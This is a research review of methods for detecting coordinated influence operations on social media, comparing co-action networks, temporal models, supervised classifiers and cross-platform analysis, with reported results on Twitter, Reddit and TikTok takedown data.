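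The team also searched for shared images in tweets about the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. An image gets a new web address each time someone uploads it, so they compared the images' colours, which let them match copies with slightly different brightness or cropping. They considered 2,945 accounts and kept the strongest 1% of connections between them. This left 315 accounts in three groups, one supporting the protests and two opposing them. The members of each group shared unusually similar images, but that doesn't show whether an operator ran any of the accounts.

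In three of their case studies, the researchers could also check how automated each account looked. In two of them, most of the coordinated accounts had human-like bot scores, so a search for bots would have missed those accounts.

### Taking time into account

Two accounts that share an obscure link within seconds of each other are more suspicious than two that share it in the same month. Giglietto and colleagues looked for rapid sharing of the same links to find coordinated accounts on Facebook around the Italian elections of 2018 and 2019. On Twitter, researchers looked for accounts that attacked the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, and that did so by retweeting the same post within ten seconds of its publication.

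Weber and Neumann, in *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021), inferred connections between accounts from several kinds of related action. Their method divides time into consecutive windows and compares accounts' actions within each, so two posts a few seconds apart can fall on opposite sides of a boundary and go unmatched. Magelinski and colleagues avoided this in 2022 with a five-minute window that slides from one post to the next. If one account uses a hashtag twice within the window and another uses it three times, the window adds two, the smaller number, to the strength of their connection.

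Any fixed window still has a sharp edge. With a limit of five minutes, a gap of 4:59 counts fully and a gap of 5:01 counts for nothing. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, replaced the window with a weight that fades gradually. For one modality, the strength of the connection between two accounts is:

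strength = sum, over every shared item *k* and every time gap Δ*t*, of e^(−βΔ*t*) ÷ (*n*ₖ − 1)

Here *n*ₖ is the number of accounts that used item *k*, so popular items count for less. Each time gap runs from one account's action to the other account's next matching action, and β sets how fast the evidence fades. Repeated matches add up, even if they are months apart.

In the example above, suppose that Q shares each of the three links ten minutes after P, and that β is 0.1 per minute. Each link's contribution is multiplied by e⁻¹, or 0.37, and the total strength is 0.37 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/399) = 0.28. If Q waited an hour, the strength would fall to 0.002. With β at 0.01, the strength after an hour would still be 0.41, so the result depends heavily on the choice of β.

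Iannucci and colleagues choose β by trying many values, sorting the accounts into groups at each one, and keeping the value that gives the highest modularity. Modularity measures how much denser the connections are within groups than chance would predict. This method needs no labelled accounts, and each modality can have its own β.

The model also keeps each modality in a separate layer, an arrangement called a multiplex network. The program that looks for groups searches all the layers together, so shared hashtags might connect some members of a group and shared reposts might connect others. The researchers acknowledge that the program puts everyone into some group, including ordinary users, so someone still has to decide which groups matter.

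### Central accounts instead of strong connections

*Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, a paper from the University of Southern California, tested the usual practice of keeping only the strongest connections. It examined operations from six countries using five signals: reposting the same tweets, sharing the same links, using the same hashtag sequences, reposting the same users very quickly, and writing similar text.

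With the settings from earlier studies, the average AUC for each signal was between 0.47 and 0.61. Those settings were too strict. For shared links, keeping the strongest 20% of connections instead of the strongest 0.5% raised the AUC from 0.61 to 0.72. For shared reposts, it rose from 0.55 to 0.69. Text similarity reached only 0.52 even after tuning. But the team found the better settings by using the labels, which an investigator facing a new operation wouldn't have.

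They then ranked accounts by eigenvector centrality, which gives an account a high score if it is connected to many other high-scoring accounts. Each of an operation's accounts tends to resemble many of the others, which puts it near the centre of the network, while an ordinary user's account may closely resemble only one or two others. The team also fused the five networks into one, linking two accounts if they were linked in any of the five. Centrality in this fused network reached an AUC of 0.84 and an F1 of 0.77.

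This is a large improvement, but the method has trouble when the fused network connects nearly everyone. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* reports that, on the standard benchmark of 26 operations, fused networks contained at least 60% of all possible connections. Centrality is then a weak indicator of coordination. The accounts in a small operation are also unlikely to be the most central. In a dataset with two dozen operation accounts and tens of thousands of others, the most central accounts could easily belong to members of a fan club.

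### Twenty methods on the same 26 operations

Most of these methods were first tested on one or two events, which made them hard to compare. Iannucci and colleagues ran 20 variants on all 26 benchmark operations. Five were versions of their own model, and the other 15 came from earlier work. The table gives the average rank of nine variants, where 1 would mean a method came first on every operation.

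| Method | Average rank on weighted precision | Average rank on all six measures |
|---|---|---|
| Time decay, four modalities in layers | 3.12 | 5.10 |
| Same mention within 5 minutes | 3.38 | 4.74 |
| Same hashtag within 5 minutes | 5.58 | 5.18 |
| Time decay, reposts only | 5.85 | 5.67 |
| Same link within 5 minutes | 9.96 | 10.74 |
| Reposting a user within 60 seconds | 11.08 | 10.56 |
| Identical hashtag sequence on one day | 13.35 | 12.94 |
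| Reposting a user within 10 seconds | 13.65 | 12.87 |
| Same reposts within a week (co-retweets) | 15.35 | 15.04 |

The layered model had the highest weighted precision, but the much simpler five-minute window, applied to mentions of other users, nearly matched it and did better on the six measures together. The same window did far worse when applied to links. The choice of modality therefore seems to matter at least as much as how a method treats time, and the main advantage of the layered model is that an investigator doesn't have to guess the right modality in advance.

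Iannucci and colleagues devised weighted precision, a measure that is easy to misread. For each operation account that a method groups with at least one other account, it takes the share of operation accounts in that group, then averages these shares. Operation accounts left on their own don't lower the score, so a method can score well while missing much of the operation. The best group that the layered model found usually had high precision and low recall. Three of the other measures assess only the group that best matches the labels, which an investigator without labels couldn't identify.

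Co-retweet methods ranked last and failed to detect the Iranian campaigns. Iannucci and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of the type of activity that a method tracks. This can't be the whole explanation for Iran, because the repost layer of their own model performed well on Iranian campaigns. The earlier co-retweet method counts shared reposts in seven-day windows and then applies two strict filters, which may have removed the evidence.

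The comparison doesn't include centrality in a fused network, so it can't settle whether that method or the layered model is better.

### How operators weaken the signal

An operation can become harder to find if its accounts do many irrelevant things, act at different times, or coordinate in a modality that nobody is watching. The methods differ in how much each of these hurts them:

| Method | Irrelevant actions | Staggered timing | Unwatched modality |
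|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity in one modality | Partners look less alike | Little effect over a long period | Finds nothing |
| Fixed time window in one modality | More chance matches with strangers | Matches vanish once gaps exceed the window | Finds nothing |
| Centrality in a fused network | Chance connections count as much as real ones | Mainly weakens the rapid-repost signal | Covers five signals |
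| Time decay in layers | Noise stays mostly within one layer | Connections fade and groups can split | Covers four modalities |

#### Irrelevant actions

Suppose that P and Q, the two accounts with a similarity of 1, each share 20 more links unrelated to the operation. If they choose different links, and 50 accounts share each one, the similarity between P and Q falls to 0.26. The two rare links they have in common are now a small part of what each account shares.

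The time-decay formula is less sensitive to this because it adds up only what two accounts share. The connection between P and Q keeps its full strength, while the extra links create many weak connections to strangers. Iannucci and colleagues argue that separate layers also help, since irrelevant likes, for example, can't obscure a pattern in hashtags. They did not test this directly, as their simulations varied only the timing.

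Real operations do mix political and unrelated posts. In one removed by Twitter, 260 accounts promoting Ecuador's government posted political commentary alongside football and shopping offers. Their timing still revealed coordination, with daily activity correlated above 0.8 in 5,810 of the 33,670 pairs of accounts. All the accounts also published through the same social media management tool.

#### Staggered timing

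Iannucci and colleagues simulated six coordinated accounts among 40 ordinary ones. When the six took turns, so that some were silent while others were active, the model split them into two groups and its F1 fell to 0.67. Adding a second modality restored F1 to 1.00. However, every combination they tried included at least one modality in which all six accounts were active in the same periods, so they did not test an operation that staggered its accounts in every modality.

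Pote, Flammini and Menczer's *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* argues against building time into every comparison, because accounts in one campaign may act at different times. It treats synchronised posting as one signal among several. Repetition can serve as evidence in place of speed, so two accounts that share the same twelve obscure links over a year are suspicious even if they never post on the same day.

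#### Unwatched modalities

Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior*, measured how much an investigator misses by watching only one modality, such as reposts. They compared the larger groups that each modality revealed in 11 million tweets about the 2019 British general election. Reposts and mentions revealed the same groups, but reposts shared no groups with replies and only one with links. An investigator who already tracks reposts would therefore learn little from mentions but much more from replies.

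The groups in the British data were not necessarily deceptive, so the team also used the largest Russian operation in the benchmark, with 3,293 operation accounts and 31,303 controls. They compared several ways of combining five modalities:

- **Requiring a match in all five** left only six accounts. Hardly any pair of accounts coordinates in every possible way.
- **Merging the modalities into one network**, so that a match in any of them counts, kept far more accounts but lost some groups that were visible in a single modality.
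- **Searching separate layers together** preserved nearly all of those groups and revealed others. With the researchers' preferred grouping program, it found 40 groups of operation accounts, well above the number from merging.

Finding more groups isn't always better, since splitting one group in two raises the count. The result also depends on the grouping program. With a different program, the layered search had no clear advantage on the Russian data and did worse than merging on the British data.

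Combining modalities can't recover accounts that an earlier step removed. Before looking for groups, Mannocci and colleagues removed weak connections and any accounts left isolated as a result. In the Russian data, this removed 79% of the control accounts in the mention network, but also 35% of the operation's accounts. In the link network, it removed 77% of the operation's accounts. Most of the large groups that remained consisted almost entirely of either operation accounts or controls, so the method was precise for the accounts it kept but left many others unclassified.

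### Video platforms

On TikTok, two people can publish the same message with no links or written words in common. One may zoom in on the other's video, add a caption or change the music. Imitation is also ordinary there, because the app encourages people to reuse popular sounds and respond to one another's clips.

In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) applied the co-action method to 793,000 videos that 238,000 users posted about the US presidential election in August and September 2024. Several signals from Twitter also helped to reveal suspicious groups on TikTok: identical hashtag sequences, similar videos posted within minutes of each other and links to the same websites. Some groups published near-identical videos with AI-generated voices, or used a split screen to repeat a message while getting around moderation. Many accounts had almost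 the same username or swapped names. TikTok had removed only a small fraction of these accounts.

Comparing what people said in the videos did not reveal suspicious groups. Neither did examining the use of two TikTok features: Duet, which shows a user's video beside someone else's, and Stitch, which plays it after someone else's. Ordinary users reuse and respond to videos so often that these actions are weak evidence of coordination.

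Wohlert, Vega and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms*, had more success comparing speech. They studied 24,463 videos from the two weeks before the 2024 European election in Germany, and linked accounts if their videos' transcripts were nearly the same or one contained the other. This method found copies uploaded separately, including some with visual changes that made image comparison miss them. The two studies may disagree because Wohlert and colleagues looked for reuse of the same recording, which is stronger evidence than similar wording. However, they chose their thresholds using only 20 pairs of videos, and TikTok supplied transcripts for fewer than a quarter of the videos.

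TikTok gives each piece of music or other audio an identifier, but matching these identifiers is an unreliable way to find copied videos. A video gets a new identifier when someone downloads it and uploads it again, and matching identifiers missed about 70% of the connections found by matching transcripts. It also connected people who had merely picked the same popular song. One large group used "L'amour toujours", a dance track that Germany's far right had adopted. The accounts showed no clear signs of automation and were still active long after the election, so they may well have belonged to sincere supporters.

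Comparing frames from the videos had similar problems. It missed many copies that had been zoomed in or had text added, and it linked videos that had nothing in common except long stretches of black screen.

Other groups looked much more suspicious. In one, the usernames were typically a woman's name followed by numbers, and the same person appeared on camera in several accounts. Most of the accounts posted only around the election. Timing was less useful because a short time window caught some members of a group but missed the rest. Wohlert and colleagues got better results by requiring repeated matches. Neither TikTok study had a list of known operation accounts to test against, so they show which signals lead to suspicious groups but not how many operations the methods miss.

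### The apps behind the posts

Operators choose which hashtags, links and videos to show the public, but until recently Twitter's data also named the app that published each post. An operator running hundreds of accounts from one program usually needs such an app to give the program access to Twitter's API, which lets outside software post. Pote, Flammini and Menczer examined these app records for 43 operations that Twitter removed between 2018 and 2021. They excluded very popular and very obscure apps, which left 496 apps and 21 million tweets.

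Some operators had disguised the apps. In a Saudi operation, 1,055 accounts used a group of 16 apps that included "Twitter for I phone 0". Another app copied the name of Tweetbot, a real Twitter client, but replaced a Latin letter with an identical-looking Greek one. These names could fool someone reading a post, but they stood out when the researchers compared all the app names.

The apps used for posting also revealed hidden connections between accounts. Two sets of accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency promoted the same invented story about an explosion at a chemical plant. They had no accounts in common, but one set posted through an app called "masss post4" and the other through "masss post5". Pote and her colleagues suspect that the agency had split the operation to reduce the risk of detection. In another case, five apps controlled just 12 accounts, which only retweeted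 real news organisations and fake local newspapers. Activity through four of the apps rose and fell in the same hours.

However, accounts that share an app can have different operators. Russian and Venezuelan operations both used Twibble, a commercial service that turns news feeds into tweets. Shared use of Hootsuite, another commercial tool, linked a Turkish group to a Russian one. Accounts can also act together without their owners' knowledge. The researchers opened a test account and authorised a game from the RoundYearFun family. The app then used the account to follow three cryptocurrency accounts and like four posts without telling the researchers.

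The largest group consisted of 48 apps whose names began with "erased", followed by a number. They appeared in a dozen unrelated operations, and the researchers think a company rented them out to different customers. Twitter itself may instead have given these names to apps that it or their developers had deleted. The apps' daily activity was almost uncorrelated, which fits the deletion explanation at least as well as the rental one. The researchers couldn't check because the apps no longer exist.

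The researchers used the 26 benchmark operations again to test whether apps help with detection. They began with five established signals: shared hashtags, shared links, reposts of the same tweets, reposts of the same users, and posting at the same times. For each pair of accounts, they counted the signals on which the two were more alike than chance would explain, and gave every account the highest count from any of its pairs. The median AUC was 0.56, slightly better than guessing. Adding apps as a sixth signal raised it to 0.64, and detection improved for every operation except Cuba's.

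The improvement is consistent, but 0.64 is still too low to identify individual accounts with confidence. Part of the problem may be that the score can only be a whole number from 0 to 6, which leaves many accounts tied. The 0.64 is also far below the fused network's 0.84, although that figure came from six countries' operations and differently prepared data.

Outsiders can't apply the method to newer operations on X, because the company has stopped including app names in the data it provides.

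## Classifiers that learn how operators write and behave, 2019 to 2026

A supervised classifier learns what distinguishes accounts that a platform has already exposed from ordinary ones, which might include their vocabulary, the order in which they post and reply, or their position in a network. It can then score accounts that never shared a link or hashtag with one another. A co-action network needs no examples of the operator's earlier work, because it finds accounts by their resemblance to one another.

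The labels usually come from takedown data. *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations* counts 84,262 accounts and about 120 million tweets in Twitter's releases, from 23 operations active between 2007 and 2021. Twitter included only manipulation that it could reliably attribute to a government or state-linked actor, so the data omit operations whose sponsor it could not identify.

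### How the division of the data affects the score

Researchers train a classifier on some of the labelled accounts and test it on the rest. Suppose 100 accounts in one operation all promote the same invented news site. If researchers split the accounts at random, most of the 100 go into the training set and the others into the test set. The classifier can then score almost perfectly by learning the site's name, which won't help when the operator launches another site.

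A random split measures how well a classifier finds the remaining accounts of an operation that investigators have partly uncovered. A later campaign by the same operator is a harder test because the topics and personas may have changed. To learn how well a classifier would detect a new operator, researchers have to test it on an operation that contributed nothing to the training data.

Many of these studies report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for operation accounts and the F1 for ordinary accounts. If 3% of accounts belong to an operation, a classifier that flags nobody still has a macro-F1 of about 0.49, so a score of 0.55 is only slightly better than flagging nobody.

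### Words and links

In 2020, Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues trained content classifiers on the text and links in posts, and identified state-sponsored activity on both Twitter and Reddit. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) reports that the classifiers' macro-F1 ranged from 0.74 to 0.99 across campaigns and platforms. Some operations evidently write much more recognisably than others.

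Im and colleagues also used profile descriptions, counts of individual words, the mix of languages and the use of very common words such as "the". In *Exposing Influence Campaigns in the Age of LLMs* (2022), Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues tested this classifier and another language-based one on tweets about the 2016 US election from 342 Russian trolls and 1,981 ordinary users. Both had an AUC above 0.99. Ezzeddine and colleagues suspect that the classifiers picked up mistakes typical of Russian speakers writing English. An honest Russian emigrant might make the same mistakes, and an operator can now use a language model to correct them.

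Links can be even more revealing. Gabriel, Broniatowski and Johnson (2023), in *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning*, found sites, such as riafan.ru, that made up at least 10,000 times as large a share of operation accounts' links as of ordinary accounts' links. To stop their classifiers from memorising such sites, they calculated a ratio for each one:

ratio = site's share of links from operation accounts ÷ site's share of links from ordinary accounts

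They then removed every site with a ratio above about 0.5. This left common sites that operation accounts shared relatively less often, so the classifiers had to rely mostly on patterns in which accounts shared the same links.

### Sequences of actions

An operator can rewrite a persona's posts more easily than change how the persona spends its day. Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara built a detector on this idea in 2020, using inverse reinforcement learning to estimate which rewards would explain an account's behaviour. If an account keeps posting whether or not anyone responds, this suggests that responses matter little to its user. A classifier then compares these estimates across accounts. Its AUC was 0.89 on the Russian trolls.

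Ezzeddine and colleagues classified the sequences directly. They recorded four possible actions (posting, reposting, interacting with someone, and staying silent) and three kinds of feedback (being reposted, being replied to or mentioned, and nothing). Each step in a sequence pairs the feedback with the account's response. If someone reposts an account's tweet and the account does nothing, the step is "reposted, silent". The detector works as follows:

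1. An LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence in order and remembers earlier steps, classifies a stretch of 200 steps as typical of a troll or of an ordinary user.
2. The stretch moves forward one step at a time. The share of stretches that the LSTM classifies as a troll's is the account's "troll score".
3. If the score exceeds a threshold chosen on the training accounts, the detector flags the account.

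The AUC was about 0.99 for single stretches but only 0.91 for whole accounts, which is surprising because combining many stretches should help. One possible reason is that stretches from the same account fell in both the training and test sets of the first experiment, so the LSTM could do well by recognising an account it had already seen.

The LSTM's high score for stretches also depended on feedback, without which it missed nearly all the trolls' stretches. Judging by the number of stretches in each version of the data, including feedback that the account did not answer made the trolls' sequences more than eight times as long, but the ordinary users' only 9% longer. The LSTM may therefore have learned mainly that these trolls attracted far more reactions than they answered, which is also true of celebrities.

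Schneider and colleagues found that behaviour distinguished trolls from ordinary users on Reddit better than text did. They compared 99 accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency with about 12,000 ordinary users, whose histories they shortened to match the trolls' so that a classifier couldn't tell them apart by length. Classifiers using behaviour reached a macro-F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.91 for those using text. After three actions, a simple table of what each user did in each situation reached 0.91, while text reached 0.74. Trolls often began by starting several threads in quick succession, while ordinary newcomers more often replied to other people.

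Fifty of the trolls mostly started threads, 31 mostly commented directly on other people's threads, and 18 behaved more like ordinary users. The behavioural classifiers consistently missed three accounts, which started few threads and mostly replied to others. Schneider and colleagues found no clear sign of state sponsorship in what the three wrote. Reddit may have mislabelled them or identified them from private evidence such as IP addresses, or the operators may have used them for ordinary conversation as cover.

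### Hidden influence between accounts

Another family of models tries to work out which accounts prompt others to act. The traditional tool is a Hawkes process, which gives each account a rate of activity that rises after other accounts act:

rate of account *i* at time *t* = *μ*ᵢ + sum, over earlier actions by any account *j*, of *α*ᵢⱼ × *κ*(time since that action)

Here *μ*ᵢ is account *i*'s usual rate, *α*ᵢⱼ is the influence of account *j* on account *i*, and *κ* describes how the influence fades. Suppose B normally acts 0.1 times an hour, A's influence on B is 0.5, and *κ* is e^(−*t*), with *t* in hours. Just after A posts, B's rate jumps to 0.6. An hour later it is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.28.

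*Identifying Coordinated Accounts on Social Media through Hidden Influence and Group Behaviours* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaced this fixed formula with a neural network called AMDN-HAGE. Its only inputs are account names and the times of their actions. The network learns to predict which account will act next and when, and in the process it produces a list of numbers summarising each account's behaviour. A second part of the model groups accounts with similar numbers, and an unusually small or tightly packed group is suspicious. Training alternates between the two parts, so the numbers and the groups influence each other.

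The model learns all this without labels. Sharma and colleagues used labels only to test it, on 312 Russian trolls and 1,713 ordinary accounts:

| Method | AUC without labels | AUC with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Hawkes process | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| AMDN-HAGE | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The 0.94 comes from a variant that uses a standard grouping program after training, which had a precision of 91% and a recall of 61%. Labels made a great difference to the other methods but hardly any to AMDN-HAGE, probably because the trolls' influence on one another already set them apart.

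The model can connect accounts that don't act within a fixed time window, but long, irregular delays would leave it less to learn from. This is because influence between trolls, though the strongest in the data, faded faster than influence between ordinary accounts.

Sharma and colleagues also applied the model to 119,298 accounts that discussed COVID-19 and found two suspicious groups. Twitter had suspended about 12% of the accounts in these groups, compared with 7.5% overall. The higher rate is weak evidence of coordination, since Twitter also suspends accounts for spam and other unrelated reasons.

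*Interval-censored Transformer Hawkes* (Kong, Calderon and colleagues, 2022) uses a related model to detect operations from the reactions they provoke. The model allows for gaps in the data, which are common because platforms and users delete posts.

### Graph models with language models

IOHunter combines what an account writes with its place in a co-action network. Minici, Luceri and colleagues (2025), in *IOHunter*, begin with the network that fuses five signals, including shared links and reposts. Their system then has four steps:

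1. A pretrained language model converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system averages these lists for each account.
2. A second list records roughly how many connections the account has in the network.
3. Each list determines how much weight the system gives to the different parts of the other. This is called cross-attention, and it lets the system play down irrelevant text or network information.
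4. A graph neural network combines each account's numbers with those of its neighbours, does so again, and estimates the probability that the account belongs to an operation.

The team trained and tested it on operations from six countries in the standard benchmark, with a random 60% of the accounts used for training. Its macro-F1 averaged 0.96. A classifier from *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* that learns from accounts' positions in the same network reached 0.88, and one that uses only text reached 0.86.

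Cross-attention accounts for much of the gain. When Minici and colleagues joined the two lists without it, the average fell to 0.89, and the results for China and Cuba varied widely between runs. The random split also helps, because test accounts are in the same network as training accounts. If most of an account's neighbours are known members of an operation, that alone gives the graph network a strong clue about the account.

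### From a familiar operation to a new one

Minici and colleagues also trained IOHunter on data from five countries and tested it on the sixth. The table compares the resulting macro-F1 scores with those from the random split and from eigenvector centrality, the simpler method that flags the best-connected accounts in the fused network.

| Country tested | IOHunter, random split | IOHunter, trained on the other five | Centrality |
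|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Cuba | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| UAE | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Russia | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Iran | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| China | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

IOHunter's score fell by 17 points on average when it was tested on a country it had not been trained on. For China, it did little better than a classifier that flags nobody. The centrality method did better than IOHunter in four of the six countries, although the researchers may have chosen the method's threshold using each country's own labels.

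Further training on 0.1% of the new country's training data raised IOHunter's average to 0.83. This suggests a few labels help a lot, but 0.1% is only about 14 accounts for China and less than one for Russia.

Gabriel and colleagues compared how well classifiers performed on a familiar operation, a later campaign and an unseen operation. They used two campaigns each from Russia, China and Iran, with 10,737 operation accounts and 9,793 ordinary ones. The table below gives the F1 scores. In its last two columns, the classifiers had trained only on the other two countries.

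| Classifier | Same campaign | Later campaign, same country | Unseen country, earlier campaign | Unseen country, later campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Standard neural network | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Graph neural network | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had the best score on the familiar campaign, but its score fell the most on campaigns from unseen countries. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that it had memorised patterns specific to the training data. The two neural networks did almost as well on a later campaign from an unseen country as they did after training on that country's earlier campaign.

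These scores are more encouraging than IOHunter's, perhaps because Gabriel and colleagues removed the telltale sites. Their task was also easier in some ways. Every operation account they included had at least 300 tweets and 200 shared links, and the ordinary accounts included journalists, media outlets and academics, who are unlikely to resemble a typical persona. For each classifier, they reported the best-performing set of network features.

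#### Why performance drops

An operation's topic often changes first. When an operation moves from an election to a war, it uses new words, hashtags and sites, so a content classifier loses many of its clues. Personas also change, which affects classifiers that use profile descriptions. Linvill and Warren had earlier found that the Internet Research Agency gave its Twitter accounts personas specialised for different roles.

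A change of role can mislead a behavioural classifier even if the operator stays the same. In Ezzeddine and colleagues' study, 20 trolls posted and joined conversations but seldom reposted. About 60% of them had a troll score below 0.8, compared with about 20% of the other trolls. A classifier trained on accounts that broadcast messages would probably miss many members of an operation that relied on replies.

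Operators also change tactics over time. The Chinese and Iranian campaigns that Twitter reported in 2019 showed little sign of sharing the same links in quick succession. Accounts in the later campaigns from both countries did this much more than ordinary accounts. A classifier trained only on the earlier campaigns would have had few examples of the tactic.

Classifiers also lose performance when they have relied on patterns in the data that have nothing to do with operators. For example, the control accounts in the benchmark by Seckin and colleagues have incomplete histories, and a classifier that relied on this to identify them would fail once every account had a complete history.

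### Behaviour change and repurposed accounts

Operators can also buy, hijack or revive an account that already has followers and years of harmless posts. Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer documented large numbers of Twitter accounts that abruptly changed identity and purpose. A classifier that averages an account's whole history may mostly measure the previous owner's behaviour.

Schneider and colleagues simulated hijacked accounts by generating histories that began with an ordinary Reddit user's behaviour and continued with a troll's. When the ordinary part made up 10% of the history, the behavioural classifier's F1 was 0.90 and the text classifier's was 0.88. At 50%, the scores were 0.86 and 0.87, and the behavioural results varied much more between runs. The behavioural classifier therefore seems to lose its advantage when the ordinary part is long, although real hijacked accounts might not switch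 from one behaviour to the other as neatly as the simulated ones.

A change in an account's behaviour might itself be evidence of manipulation. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accounts change over time using BLOC, a system that writes an account's activity as a string of symbols. *T* is an original post, *r* a repost, *p* a reply and a dot a long pause, so "p.T.r" means a reply, a post and a repost with long pauses between them. A second string records whether each post contained text, links, hashtags, images or mentions.

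The researchers cut each string into segments, for example wherever the account paused for more than an hour, and compared each segment with the next. One of their measures uses file compression:

distance = (compressed size of both segments together − smaller compressed size) ÷ larger compressed size

If two segments each compress to 40 bytes and compress together to 44, the second adds little new information and the distance between them is 0.1. If they compress together to 76 bytes, the distance is 0.9. For each account, the researchers counted how many distances fell into each of ten ranges, once for actions and once for content. A simple classifier then labelled the account according to the known accounts with the most similar counts.

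Human accounts usually changed moderately, while some sets of bots hardly changed and others changed drastically. But in fox8, a network of 1,140 bots that used ChatGPT to write posts, the bots' actions changed about as much as humans' did. Only the changes in content set them apart, because the bots varied the make-up of their posts more. Some operations, including one from Venezuela and one from Uganda, were also hard to distinguish from ordinary accounts by changes in their actions.

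Across 32 operations, the method reached an average F1 of 0.88. Three ways of finding coordination, based on synchronised posting, shared hashtags and shared reposts, averaged 0.76, 0.56 and 0.53. But this comparison flatters the new method in three ways:

- **Familiar operations:** the researchers held out one account at a time, so the classifier had already trained on the rest of the same operation.
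- **Sparse controls:** many control accounts had posts from only a few of the weeks studied, and the resulting gaps could look like distinctive pauses or changes.
- **Equal numbers:** half the accounts in each test belonged to the operation. A detector that flags everyone then has an F1 of 0.67, which is exactly what the hashtag method scored on nine operations.

If only 1 account in 100 belonged to an operation, and the classifier's recall and false alarm rate stayed the same, fewer than one in ten of the accounts it flagged would belong to the operation.

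Ariyarathne and colleagues did not test the method on a set of accounts known to have changed hands. People also change their habits when they get a new job or take up a cause. A change in behaviour could still help investigators choose which old accounts to examine, especially if several switched to the same topic at about the same time.

### When labels are worth the cost

A supervised classifier needs exposed accounts, comparable ordinary accounts and, judging by its results on new operations, fresh examples as operators change. Classifiers that use feedback also need a record of how other users responded to the accounts. Twitter's releases contain what operation accounts did but not those responses, and Ezzeddine and colleagues note that nobody can collect them after a suspension. Researchers must therefore have recorded the conversation before the platform removed the accounts.

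The methods also vary greatly in how much computation they need. A basic co-action network mostly requires counting and comparing shared items. IOHunter builds five such networks, runs a language model on the posts and then trains a neural network. Its developers used a server with four graphics processors. Mannocci and colleagues point out that a classifier gives only a yes or no for each account. It does not show which accounts work together, so an investigator may still need a network to find out.

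The extra accuracy is most useful when a platform has found part of an operation and wants to find the rest. The new accounts then resemble the training data, so random-split scores such as IOHunter's 0.96 are relevant. A classifier also helps when accounts avoid copying one another. On an operation from Bangladesh, the behaviour-change classifier had an F1 of 0.93, while the shared-repost method scored zero. On one from Spain, where accounts reposted the same material, the shared-repost method scored 0.98 and the classifier only 0.81, so labelling accounts to train the classifier would have brought no benefit.

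Methods that need no labels are a better starting point for detecting an operation unlike any seen before. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (Smith, Ehrett and Warren, 2024) describes a method that groups accounts that have similar characteristics and promote similar narratives. On five operations from three countries, it came close to a supervised benchmark, even when operation accounts were a tiny share of those discussing a topic. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that looks for accounts with unusual posting times and language. It outperformed earlier methods on five datasets, but it relies on a large language model, so doing without labels does not always save computation.

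## Operations that spread over many platforms, 2014 to 2026

A detector that compares only accounts on X can't match them with accounts on Reddit or a local forum, however similar they are. Operators exploit this through at least five kinds of cross-platform hopping, each of which hides different evidence from a single-platform detector.

| Pattern | What the operator does | What a detector on one platform loses |
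|---|---|---|
| Parallel personas | Runs different invented people on several platforms at once | Links to the operator's known accounts |
| Single-use accounts | Posts once from each account, on many sites | Account history and repeated actions |
| Planting and amplifying | Publishes on a small site, then shares the link on a large one | The accounts that published the material |
| Return elsewhere | Opens accounts on another platform after a suspension | The record of the suspended accounts |
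| Domain rotation | Keeps changing the web domains that its accounts share | Shared links, and the benefit of blocking a known site |

### Parallel personas: the Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency, based in St Petersburg, operated on Facebook, Twitter and Reddit during the same years. It ran thousands of Twitter accounts, and its staff spent much of their time on Reddit telling jokes. On Facebook, its pages Heart of Texas and United Muslims of America called people to opposing sides of a protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston on 21 May 2016, and protesters and counterprotesters came.

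In April 2018, Reddit listed 944 accounts that it suspected of belonging to the agency. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) report in *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* that these accounts had made more than 14,000 posts, most often in r/funny. The most successful account, opened in 2015, had collected about 99,000 karma, Reddit's measure of how much other users like an account's posts.

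The agency's jokes on r/funny contained nothing that would have led Reddit's staff to a protest page in Texas. A detector trained on the agency's Twitter accounts would also have been less reliable at finding its Reddit accounts. Tian and Rizoiu tested several detectors on 96 of the Reddit accounts. One that compares the meaning of posts had an AUC of 0.98 when trained on Reddit data, but 0.81 when trained on Twitter data. The agency's accounts posted more than ordinary users on Twitter but less than ordinary users on Reddit. Ranking Reddit accounts by posts per day therefore put most of the agency's accounts near the bottom, with an AUC of 0.125, which is worse than chance.

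Their working hours changed much less. On both platforms the accounts were busiest during office hours in Moscow, presumably because the same kind of salaried staff ran them. Working hours can help investigators choose which accounts to examine, but many honest organisations also keep office hours, and the Iranian operation in the same study kept hours that overlapped with the agency's. Tian and Rizoiu could also recover the activity of only 146 of the 944 Reddit accounts, and the more active accounts were more likely to survive.

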